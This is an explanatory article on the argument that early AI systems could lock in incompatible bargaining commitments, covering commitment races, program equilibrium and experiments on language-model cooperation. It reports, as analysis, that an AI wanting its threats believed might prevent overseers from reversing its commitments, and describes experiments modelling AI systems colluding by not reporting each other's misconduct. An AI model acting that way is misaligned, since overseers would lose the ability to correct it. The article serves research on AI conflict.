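# How the AI bargaining lock-in argument depends on takeoff speed and on when AI systems can commit irrevocably

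## What is the argument that early AI bargaining policies could become permanent?

The lock-in argument about bargaining claims that the first powerful AI systems could bind themselves to bad ways of settling disputes, and that neither people nor wiser later systems could then release them. A *bargaining policy* is the rule by which an agent decides what to demand, accept, threaten or concede in a dispute over resources. *Lock-in* occurs when changing such a policy becomes impossible or prohibitively difficult. Those who accept the argument conclude that research and policy aimed specifically at preventing damaging conflict between AI systems should start now. Much of the writing on the argument comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small research group that works on worst-case outcomes of advanced AI.

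### Why rational parties can end in costly conflict

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni 2026) follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. Its examples include algorithmic trading, litigation, diplomacy between national AI projects, and negotiations over norms for settling space. Two AI systems are also bargaining when they must agree on how to share computing power, or on what instructions to give a successor they are training together.

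Fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, so there is usually a settlement that both would have preferred. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) starts from three explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave for why rational parties still go to war: they may be unable to commit credibly to peaceful terms, they may have private information about their strength and reason to misrepresent it, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

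Clifton gives little weight to indivisible prizes as a cause of conflict, citing an example from Robert Powell. Two countries dispute an indivisible territory worth *d* to each. One would win a war with probability *p*, and each would lose *c* in the fighting. War is then worth *pd* − *c* to that country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the other. If both trust the same estimate of *p*, they can draw lots at those odds instead, which gives them expected values of *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d* and leaves each better off by *c*. For example, if *d* is 100, *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 20, war is worth 40 and 20, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40. The difficulty is getting both sides to trust the estimate and honour the draw, which are problems of information and commitment.

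Parties can also fail because they prefer different settlements and do not converge on one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements*, call this miscoordination, and they point to negotiations over climate change, nuclear proliferation and military disputes as places where bargaining problems arise. The simplest model of it is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either swerve or drive on. Clifton gives the game these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

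| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Chicken has two equilibria without randomness, and in each, one driver keeps going while the other swerves. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and if both act on that preference, they crash. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Clifton mentions this equilibrium but doesn't calculate it. With these payoffs, each driver swerves 90% of the time, so they crash in one encounter out of a hundred. Each driver's expected payoff is −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 each would get if both swerved.

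If the first driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the second faces a choice between −1 and −10 and will swerve, which raises the first driver's payoff to 1. Throwing out the wheel is a *credible commitment*, meaning that it binds the driver's future conduct and the other side has good reason to believe it will hold. But if both drivers throw out their wheels before either has seen the other do it, neither can undo the decision and both get −10. Running that risk can still be rational. Suppose that two uncommitted drivers would both swerve, and that the other driver has already committed, unseen, with probability *q*. Committing without knowing what the other driver has done then has an expected payoff of 1 − 11*q*, compared with −*q* for holding back, so committing has the higher expected payoff whenever *q* is below 10%.

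### Two successors that each demand 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) contains the example that comes closest to the worry about AI. Two AI systems contest a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. There is a *verification delay* between when one system does this and when the other can confirm it. The first system locks in its successor, and the second, which hasn't seen this yet, does the same. By the time each has checked on the other, the two demands total 120% of the resource. The original systems might have reconsidered, but they have handed the decision to successors that cannot.

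If both systems demand 60%, the outcome depends on what each does when bargaining fails. They may leave the resource alone or go to war. Suppose, for illustration, that a war destroys four fifths of the resource and leaves each system with 10%. Each would have done far better to accept the 40% that the other's demand left over. A demand of 60% is not extravagant, and if only one system had made it, they would have divided the resource peacefully, though somewhat unequally.

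Systems this capable could attach a condition to their demands, such as "demand 60% unless the other side has locked in a demand that conflicts with mine". In a later essay, *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni explains why they might decline to. If one party is known to back down whenever demands are incompatible, its counterpart has a reason to demand more. A party that foresees this may prefer a rigid demand and accept some risk of conflict. DiGiovanni claims only that neither intelligence nor the ability to make conditional commitments guarantees compatible demands. The stronger claims that miscoordination is inevitable, or that it is rational, seem false to him.

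### How the argument took shape

Parts of the idea predate the argument. In a *commitment race*, each agent gains by committing before the others, and so commits before it understands enough. Kokotajlo, whose post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) gave this worry its usual name, wrote that people had been thinking about it since at least 2016, and later corrected the date to 2009. He said he held his claims weakly and ended by saying that he was "not certain that this is a big problem", but in a note added in September 2020 he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

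Clifton's agenda of January 2020 made the worry a research programme at CLR, with Kokotajlo's races as one of many topics. In March 2021 Torges argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that neither aligning AI systems nor making them superhumanly intelligent would be enough to prevent bargaining failure. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni addressed the objection that general safety work, or the AI systems themselves, will solve the problem, and set out conditions that must hold for specialized work to be effective. DiGiovanni returned to the objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He observed that agents who want the same outcome can use better technology to solve collective problems posed by nature, but that there is no obvious guarantee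 that growing capability will solve bargaining problems, which are posed by other agents.

Researchers also worked on a remedy. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published a version in 2017, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. By 2026, CLR's work on conflict centred on SPIs. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, the group held a workshop in February on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely, and it published DiGiovanni's agenda in April. Outside participants at the workshop asked for more conceptual clarification and for tests of models for unambiguously bad behaviour, which suggests the field is young. The case for lock-in still rests on game theory, invented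 examples and historical analogy, and its main proponents cite and thank one another.

### The five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out as a list. Reconstructed from their writings, it runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI systems will bargain with one another over high stakes.
2. Some of them will be able to bind their own future conduct, or that of their successors.
3. They may do so early, before they or their overseers know enough to choose well. *(A premise about timing.)*
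4. Nobody will be able to undo the result. *(Partly about timing.)*
5. Work done now can change what they bind themselves to. *(A premise about timing.)*

If all five hold, and the conflicts would be bad enough, then work on the problem is urgent.

High-stakes bargaining requires more than one party, so it matters whether the outcome is *multipolar*, with several AI-equipped actors of comparable power, or *unipolar*, with one dominant actor. Clifton grants that a single dominant actor would seem to make conflict less likely, at least once its dominance is established, but he doubts that the full analysis is so simple. Where there are several actors, *intent alignment*, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want, does not rule out conflict. Torges compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so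 both were in a broad sense aligned with human values, yet they came close to causing one. The analogy shows that great danger is possible even when both sides have good intentions, but one crisis that ended without war is weaker evidence about how often such crises end badly.

Whether an AI system can bind itself depends on what the technology permits. Clifton lists credible commitment among the things that machine intelligence may change, along with the ability to modify oneself or build successors and the ability to model other agents. Kokotajlo says that a person can seldom summon lifelong resolve at will, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. This premise leaves open when AI systems could make such commitments, and the next step of the argument depends heavily on that timing.

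The premise is about commitments that are both early and unwise, because a commitment made after long reflection is a much smaller worry. It therefore depends on whether systems become able to bind themselves before they, or the people in charge of them, become good at bargaining. The gap between these two moments may depend on *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which counts as fast if it takes days to months and as gradual if it takes years or longer. Kokotajlo expects hasty commitments because of the race. Even without haste, Torges points out, training may accidentally fix a system's expectations about other agents, merely through the random numbers from which training starts.

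People can also cause lock-in, even with good intentions. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, as a protection against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve even a change designed to make threats less harmful. The developers could have kept that option open, with little downside, by writing in an exception beforehand. DiGiovanni offers this far-fetched case only as an illustration, but it shows how lock-in could happen without anyone deliberately seeking an advantage.

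Permanence is the argument's most demanding premise, because people often revise bad policies and AI systems presumably would too. The argument requires the *correction window*, the period in which people or better-informed later systems can still change a policy, to close before anybody notices the mistake. Kokotajlo describes how this might happen. Two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

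The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable mathematical accounts of fair division, each supported by a theorem, but they can produce very different splits. Suppose two systems must divide 100 units of a resource and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each values every unit it can use equally, but the first can use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives 50 to each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 50 for the first and 100 for the second, so they receive about 33 and 67. If the first system is committed to the Nash solution and the second to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, together they demand about 117 units, more than the 100 available.

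Torges argues that greater intelligence does not guarantee that successors will agree on one standard. Choosing a standard favours one side over the other, so the choice is itself a bargaining problem, and development may already have fixed the successors' preferences about it. He concedes that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to reason their way to a common standard. The premise needs more than the lack of a guarantee, because a successor that can still change its mind, even if it might not, has not been locked in.

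The last premise gives a reason to work on the problem now. Torges thinks that today's developers may be better placed to agree than the systems that come after them, because they can hardly tell which arrangement would favour whom, while all of them can see the value of avoiding a catastrophe. DiGiovanni expects less from early work. He thinks advanced systems will probably adopt SPIs without any help, but calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", because AI systems or people might rule the option out by mistake beforehand. On that view, the value of early work depends on how often a crude commitment would otherwise come first.

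## What would an AI system need in order to commit irrevocably?

To commit irrevocably over something important, an AI system needs a way to bind its future conduct, a way to prove to others that it has done so, protection against anyone who might later undo the binding, and control over what is at stake. *Commitment capability*, the ability to bind one's own or a successor's future conduct, therefore consists of several abilities. AI systems may gain these abilities at different times, and the danger depends on the order in which they gain them.

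### The parts of commitment capability

An AI system could bind itself by changing its own code or trained weights so that it will no longer take some option. It could also build a successor or subordinate agent with fixed instructions that others can audit, and hand the decision to it. Or it could give control to an automated enforcer, such as a program that holds a deposit and pays it to the other side if the depositor breaks a promise. Proposals for AI-enforced treaties between states rely on such an enforcer. AI systems can use binding commitments to keep the peace as well as to make threats. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton 2022, part of a series with Martin and DiGiovanni) describes a "value handshake", in which two systems agree on a treaty, then build a successor whose goal is to act on it.

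In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an agent can fix some constraints early and leave the rest open until it has learned more. It might, for example, delegate its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. Even a partial commitment like this can rule out good policies if the constraint is badly chosen.

An AI system would also need to prove to its counterparts that it has committed. Clifton suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until satisfied. People cannot do this, but they have signals that machines lack. In his 2020 agenda, Clifton gives the example of visible anger, which evolution has made a credible sign of intent. He also describes a "credibility gap" between code and action. In his example, two robots play a game by pressing buttons, and each can read the other's program but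 cannot confirm that the program controls the other's hand.

A commitment device must also last. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists software code, model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions as possible devices, but all of these can change. If a model commits itself by changing its own weights, a developer who kept an older copy can undo the change by restoring it. A rival that expects the developer to do this has less reason to give way. An AI system that wants its threats believed may therefore have a reason to prevent its overseers from reversing them.

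Finally, the system needs authority over something that matters. A trading agent that can never accept less than a certain price binds only the account it trades from. An AI adviser may hold rigidly to a demand, but this does not bind a government that can ignore the adviser. For a bad commitment to cause a catastrophe, the system must control weapons, large amounts of computing power or some other major resource, or its overseers must have agreed in advance to act on its decisions.

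### Programs that can read each other

The standard model of binding with proof is *program equilibrium*, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's source code and then chooses an action for the player who submitted it. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

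The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use these standard payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

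Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two rational players who choose actions directly both defect and get 1 each. Suppose instead that both submit Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switched to a program that differed by even one character, the other's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable, even though the players meet only once and no court enforces an agreement between them.

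Duclaux and colleagues point out that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The ability to commit therefore makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. In bargaining, the parties may also disagree about which cooperative outcome to aim for. Suppose two systems each submit a matching program that gives its own author 60% of the resource and fights if the codes differ. Because each program favours a different system, the codes differ and the systems fight.

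Exact matching is also brittle. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, notes that a program written differently will fail the comparison even if it behaves identically. Theorists have responded with programs that search for mathematical proofs. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects, so no opponent can exploit it. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that if the length limit is high enough, two copies of DupocBot will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will, which seems circular.

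Proofs of this sort exist for small programs written for the purpose. Glass considers formal verification hopeless for general programs whose authors may be trying to deceive the reader. He recalls a 2013 open tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three finishers ignored that code and played at random.

### Promises that others can check only afterwards

Some commitments require much less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies *ex post verifiable commitments*, promises whose breach others can detect by watching what happens. The simplest is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. In another kind, the parties credibly reveal what each would have done by default and promise actions that depend on those defaults.

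A third kind uses what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened, and each can claim it by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. If both announce, they share control, which is worth 2 to each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. Before acting, the countries could agree on an outcome for each combination of "announce" and "navy". Each would then write one of the two words on a piece of paper, and they would reveal the papers together and carry out the matching outcome. If only one has written "navy", for instance, they hold a public lottery for the full seaway, which that country has a two-thirds chance of winning. Winning is worth 8 and losing −1, so the lottery is worth 5 on average to that country and 2 to the other.

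The countries choose the other outcomes so that each token payoff equals 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2:

| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last outcome, but their formula gives −4, the same as an even lottery between shared control and war.) The token game keeps a penalty for two navies because otherwise both countries would have reason to write "navy". Its incentives have the same structure as the original game's, so the countries should make the same choices in both. If they do, neither is worse off in the token game. Both do better in the token game when they write the same word. When only one writes "navy", that country gets 5 in either game, while the other gets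 2 in the token game instead of 0.

An observer can check that the countries honoured the result without knowing how either reached its decision, so people and governments can make such promises as well as machines can. But something must still punish a breach, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest reputation or the courts. Reputation may work poorly for AI agents. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that operators can start and stop such agents at will, so the agents may have no stable reputation to lose. A later penalty also wouldn't help much if the breach had already started a devastating war.

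Some threats, too, can be verified only after the fact. If a system vows to fight unless it receives 60%, its rival can test the vow by refusing, but by then the fight may have begun. Checking conduct afterwards therefore works much better for supporting peaceful agreements than for avoiding clashes between rigid demands.

### Barriers to using commitment for peace

If AI systems could bind themselves and prove it, they could avoid some of the conflicts that trouble human governments. Clifton and colleagues name two barriers to such commitments. One is strategic pressure early in a takeoff with several rivals. Suppose two systems cannot inspect each other, but each could design a more transparent successor. If the design work is slow and difficult, a system that does it may fall behind a rival that spends the same time gaining power. Neither can then safely start the work first, even if both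 would prefer that all systems were transparent.

The other barrier is computational. Clifton imagines negotiations between vast AI civilizations whose willingness to fight depends on too many factors for anyone to summarize. Learning what such a civilization would do might require simulations that take a lot of computing power, and even then the other side might be unable to confirm that the information it received was true. This barrier could persist long after takeoff.

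The same essay adds that in a slow takeoff, early AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors, examine a rival's inner workings or reflect reliably on their own thinking. They would then be little better than people at solving information and commitment problems.

These obstacles weaken the lock-in argument in one respect. A system that cannot prove a peaceful commitment may be equally unable to prove that it is committed to a threat, and so may have less to gain from committing to one. But the obstacles interfere more with proving a commitment than with making it. A system could quickly remove an option from its own code, while building a successor that a suspicious rival can understand could take far longer.

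Even with every obstacle removed, agents could still make incompatible demands. Clifton points out that however good their proofs are, agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about what others have committed to. As a partial remedy, he suggests that agents commit to a series of fallback procedures. If their demands clash, they try a second bargaining process, and if that fails, a third. They must set up these procedures before any rigid demand becomes binding.

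### Why the order of arrival matters

The following table compares some possible orders. It is a simplification, since each ability will probably develop by degrees.

| What AI systems can do | What they still lack | Consequence for bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Control large stakes | Binding and proof | They can fight, but can still change their policies |
| Prove their present intentions | Binding | Each can read the other, but either may change its mind |
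| Bind themselves and prove it promptly | Durability | Commitments hold until the systems or their overseers revise them |
| Bind themselves durably and prove it promptly | Large stakes | Mistakes are permanent but cheap |
| Bind themselves durably over large stakes | Prompt proof | Two systems can lock in incompatible demands before either knows |

The last row describes the dangerous case. It works like the game of Chicken, where a driver who throws out the steering wheel gains only if the other driver sees it in time. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* formalizes the verification delay by dividing an encounter at a time *T*, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. Before *T*, each agent can commit itself, gather information or prepare in other ways.

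Suppose two systems each pick a random moment within a 100-day period to lock in a high demand, but hold back if they learn that the other has already done so. If proof of a commitment is immediate, they never both commit. With a verification delay of one day, they both commit about 2% of the time, rising to 19% with a ten-day delay and 51% with a thirty-day delay. If the payoffs are those of Chicken, with −10 each for a crash, the ten-day delay leaves each system with an average of −1.9, when both could have had 0 by never committing. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the risk depends on how long the delay is relative to the period over which the systems might commit.

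If AI systems could never prove their commitments, however, they would have little strategic reason to make them, because a rival won't back down in response to a commitment it cannot verify. Accidents in training or mistakes by developers could still produce such commitments. The strategic danger is therefore greatest when systems expect to be able to prove their commitments eventually, but not soon enough to stop a rival from making its own.

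Systems might even lengthen the delay on purpose. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an agent, Alice, wants to adopt a sophisticated bargaining program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Another agent, Bob, might take advantage of this by locking in a high demand before she can commit. Alice can discourage him by refusing to receive information about his commitments, because a demand she doesn't know about can't influence her. But Bob might do the same, and then neither would learn of the other's commitment in time.

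### How transparency restrains and encourages commitment

Greater transparency can therefore make irrevocable commitments either more or less likely, as Clifton argued in 2020. A country that monitors another closely is likely to notice an attempt to build a doomsday device, and can respond before the device is ready. But a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. Clifton leaves open when each effect would prevail, but it depends partly on when the transparency begins. Transparency about preparations gives the other side a chance to object or negotiate, while transparency only after a commitment is complete mainly benefits whoever finishes first.

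Clifton also asks whether AI systems that are becoming harder for their overseers to understand might commit early, while others can still understand them well enough to believe their commitments. Nobody has tested this idea, which assumes that the systems foresee their loss of transparency and care about their later bargaining position.

Small improvements in credibility can do harm even if perfect credibility would do good. Clifton warns that actors whose threats become somewhat more believable may make more of them, and that carrying out the extra threats could do more harm than the avoided conflicts would have done. The law limits this risk by restricting what people can commit to. Clifton notes that people usually can't ask the state to lock them up if they fail to carry out a threat. An automated enforcer could enforce such a commitment unless someone designed it not to.

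Even cooperation between AI systems can be unwelcome to outsiders. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that have only partial information about one another, such as two AI agents that know only that they come from the same company. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. Cooperation here represents collusion, such as two AI systems each declining to report the other's misconduct to human overseers. Because the experiments use formal programs rather than deployed AI systems, they show how transparency could increase collusion, but not how large the effect would be in practice.

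### What current AI agents can do

Today's language models readily make promises, but a promise doesn't bind them unless something enforces it. Wyse and colleagues used a board game to measure the difference enforcement makes. Two players cross a four-by-four grid and must give up a coloured chip to enter most squares. Each starts with plenty of one colour and none of the other player's colour. On many boards a player cannot finish without help, so the players can promise to give up chips for each other's later moves. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

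When nothing enforced the promises, the players failed to honour 32% of them on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Some of these failures may have happened because a player had run out of chips and could not pay. When the players negotiated a contract that software carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts left in ordinary language, with another model deciding what they covered, did less well. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with software contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. Players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer additional trades, often because they thought the contract already gave them enough. Most of the models played each board only once under each type of contract, so the averages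 are more informative than any single model's result.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar gap between cooperation with and without enforcement. It tested six models in four games where each player has a selfish reason not to cooperate, and scored the results from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). Without any help, the models averaged about 7%. The average rose to about 70% when they could propose and vote on mediators, which are programs that choose moves for every player who delegates to them. Contracts that made payments depend on the players' moves raised it to about 80%. The models designed these arrangements themselves, which is part of commitment capability, but the researchers' software made the arrangements binding.

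Other experiments test whether models can read commitments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. That is impressive, but researchers wrote these programs for study rather than to deceive a rival. Newer models may well do better.

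Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. The programs could read each other's code as they ran, and the agents could inspect their opponent's previous program before writing their next one. The programs used the opponent's code most at the start, and later the agents relied more on how their opponents had behaved. Each program bound its agent for only ten rounds of play, after which the agent could replace it.

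Glass replaced code with written descriptions of strategies. For every pairing of nine strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 read both descriptions and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money or keep it all. The strategy that always kept the money received a share only from the one that always shared, and it finished last. The winning strategy shared with any strategy that would share with it. When two such strategies meet, mutual sharing and mutual refusal both satisfy their rules, so Claude has to pick one. Judging descriptions by their meaning avoids the brittleness of exact matching, but Claude can misinterpret them. The setup also removes the commitment problem, because Claude applies each description and the players cannot depart from it.

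In all four experiments with language models, the researchers' rules or software made the commitments binding, and the stakes were points in a game. None of the experiments tested whether a model could change its own weights, or fix a successor's instructions, in a way its developers could not reverse. Whether models would endorse an unwise commitment is a separate question, because a model can approve of a commitment it has no power to make.

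## Will AI systems bargain well before they can bind themselves?

If AI systems become good at bargaining before they can bind themselves, they will rarely make foolish commitments. The lock-in argument requires the opposite order, in which systems make binding commitments before they know enough to choose good ones.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't carry out the threat, which protected her from her own bad judgement. Kokotajlo once resolved to always follow a principle of decision theory he had just learned, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. AI systems may lack this protection. Whether they will need it depends on how strongly competition pushes them to commit early and how skilled they will be by then.

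### Why agents would commit too early

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how they came to face their present options. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate. It will also usually give in to a credible threat, because refusing would only make its own situation worse. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can set the terms, since the other will treat the commitment as a fact and adapt to it. ("First" here refers to the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, which may differ from the order on the clock.)

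Reputation normally restrains this behaviour. Even a purely calculating child will refuse to hand over lunch money if paying would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo thinks reputation may fail when the stakes are high enough. He also cites the folk theorem, a game theory result implying that very unequal outcomes can be stable even among players who meet repeatedly.

The advantage of moving first can make everyone commit too soon. In an invented example, two systems will divide 100 units of a resource, and each can commit to a demand now or study bargaining for a year first. If both study, they agree on 50 each. If only one commits now, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both commit now, there is a 20% chance that their demands clash and leave each with 10. Otherwise they get 50 each, so each gets 42 on average.

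| | Second system studies | Second system commits now |
|---|---|---|
| **First system studies** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **First system commits now** | 60, 40 | 42, 42 |

Committing now is better for each system whatever the other does, so both commit and average 42, even though each would get 50 if both kept studying. If the chance of a clash were above 25%, a system that expected its rival to commit would do better to keep studying, but one that expected its rival to wait would still gain by committing, as in Chicken. The risk of a clash therefore weakens the incentive to commit early but doesn't remove it.

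Kokotajlo compares a commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either claiming the larger part of a growing pot or passing. Both benefit from letting the pot grow, but each would like to claim the larger part just before the other does. Players who reason backwards from the last turn conclude that the first player should claim it immediately. Agents in a commitment race similarly give up a better understanding of the world and of each other when they commit early.

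An agent might try to escape the race by becoming *updateless*, which means acting on the policy it would have chosen before learning about its situation. Learning of a rival's threat would then no longer change its behaviour. Kokotajlo regards this as making many commitments at once, and so as another form of the race. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it must still decide how long to think before becoming updateless.

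His example of two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullying shows that a bad commitment can come from a defensive motive. In the earlier numerical version, each system demands about 17 units more than the other's rule allows. By its own rule, each asks for exactly what it is owed and the other is the bully. Both rules are defensible, and the mistake was to punish violations of one of them severely without leaving a margin for honest disagreement.

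An obvious objection is that intelligent systems would see this coming, since even human readers can. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the benefits of further thought, but the race would still make them commit too soon. When they commit, they might know less than people do in some relevant respect, or make errors that people haven't anticipated. He also considers the objection that a system that accepts an argument for committing immediately would accept many other bad arguments for acting immediately, and so would be too easily fooled to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but doesn't want to count on it. In the example above, neither system is gullible, because committing now is the better choice for each.

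The argument is much weaker for agents that are not consequentialists in Kokotajlo's sense. If a system cares how a threat came about, and will accept a worse outcome rather than reward it, rivals gain less by committing first. People often behave this way. AI systems trained on human writing might too, although training them to pursue goals efficiently could weaken the tendency.

### The case that capable agents will avoid conflict

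The opposing view is that agents able to wage a damaging conflict will also be able to avoid it. Researchers credit the political scientist Allan Dafoe with naming it the *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

The argument that AI systems will bargain well before they can bind themselves is that the skills needed to fight a catastrophic war would also help them avoid one. To fight such a war, a system would have to plan far ahead, predict its opponent's moves and keep control of its own forces or successors. These skills would also help it see that fighting wastes resources, predict which demands its rival will refuse, and design a treaty that both sides can enforce. It could also recognize a commitment race and look for a way out that benefits both sides. If this is right, there would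 be little or no time in which AI systems were competent enough to cause a disaster by bargaining badly but not competent enough to prevent one.

Human experience gives some reason to expect AI systems to bargain well, since brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare in most societies today. But Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might differ from humans because they could make more drastic commitments and prove them more easily, and some might be hard to retaliate against. They might also care less about reputation, partly because they may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. And people do still fight, especially where no government can stop them. These are good reasons not to rely on the human record, but they do not establish that AI systems would do worse, because drastic and provable commitments can support treaties as well as threats.

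The hypothesis is more convincing when its supporters can describe how a competent agent would respond to threats. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described one policy for responding in *planecrash*, a work of fiction, and Mikhail Samin applied it to threats and commitment races in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*.

The Ultimatum Game illustrates the policy. One player proposes how to divide $10. If the other accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. A responder who accepts anything will soon receive offers of $1. A responder who rejects everything below $5 encourages fair offers, but gets nothing when the proposer thinks a smaller share is fair and offers that. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the responder sometimes accepts an unfair offer, with a probability just low enough that the proposer does no better on average than by offering $5.

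Suppose that $5 each is fair and the proposer tries to keep $6. The responder then accepts with a probability slightly below five in six, so the proposer averages slightly less than $5. A commenter on Samin's post suggested the simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which also makes $5 the proposer's best offer.

| Offer to responder | Proposer keeps if accepted | Acceptance rate under Yudkowsky's policy | Responder's average under that policy | Acceptance rate under simpler rule |
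|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 50% |
| $4 | $6 | just under 83% | $3.33 | 40% |
| $3 | $7 | just under 71% | $2.14 | 30% |
| $1 | $9 | just under 56% | $0.56 | 10% |

Samin prefers Yudkowsky's policy because it accepts as often as a responder can without becoming exploitable. The policy also makes the bullying example much less dangerous. The system that favours the Nash solution can accept a demand for 67 units, where it considers 50 fair, slightly less than 75% of the time. The two systems would then fail to agree in about a quarter of such encounters instead of all of them, and a failure would leave them with nothing rather than at war.

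Samin concludes that commitment races would hardly ever happen among smart agents. A rival that binds itself to an unfair demand gets slightly less on average than it would have got by being fair, so it has no reason to bind itself.

### Difficulties in applying the policy

One of several practical problems discussed under Samin's post is that a rejection has to be final. If a responder accepts a 9:1 split half the time but will still consider a fair offer after rejecting it, the proposer can open with 9:1 and fall back on 5:5, averaging $7 to the responder's $3. Samin suggests that the responder turn down every early offer, explain the policy, and randomize only the decision on the last offer. A commenter replied that the proposer may have an honest reason to return with a better offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth. The responder often can't tell an honest change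 of mind from a tactic, and refusing all new offers would sacrifice many good deals.

Parties may also disagree about fairness much more in real disputes than when dividing $10. Another commenter warned that in complicated negotiations the policy might waste almost as much as never giving in, unless the parties adjust their ideas of fairness over time. But if repeated rejection leads a responder to adjust, a stubborn rival may be able to exploit that too.

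A responder must also recognize a threat. Anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car, because the boulder isn't trying to gain anything. One commenter pointed out that agents therefore have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders, with fixed behaviour and no visible intentions. Samin answers that, under the policy, a responder yields to natural boulders but not to those that someone created to make it yield. To apply this rule, the responder must know where the boulder came from, and two AI systems at an early stage of development may have too little insight into each other's history to tell.

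### What if the other side has already committed?

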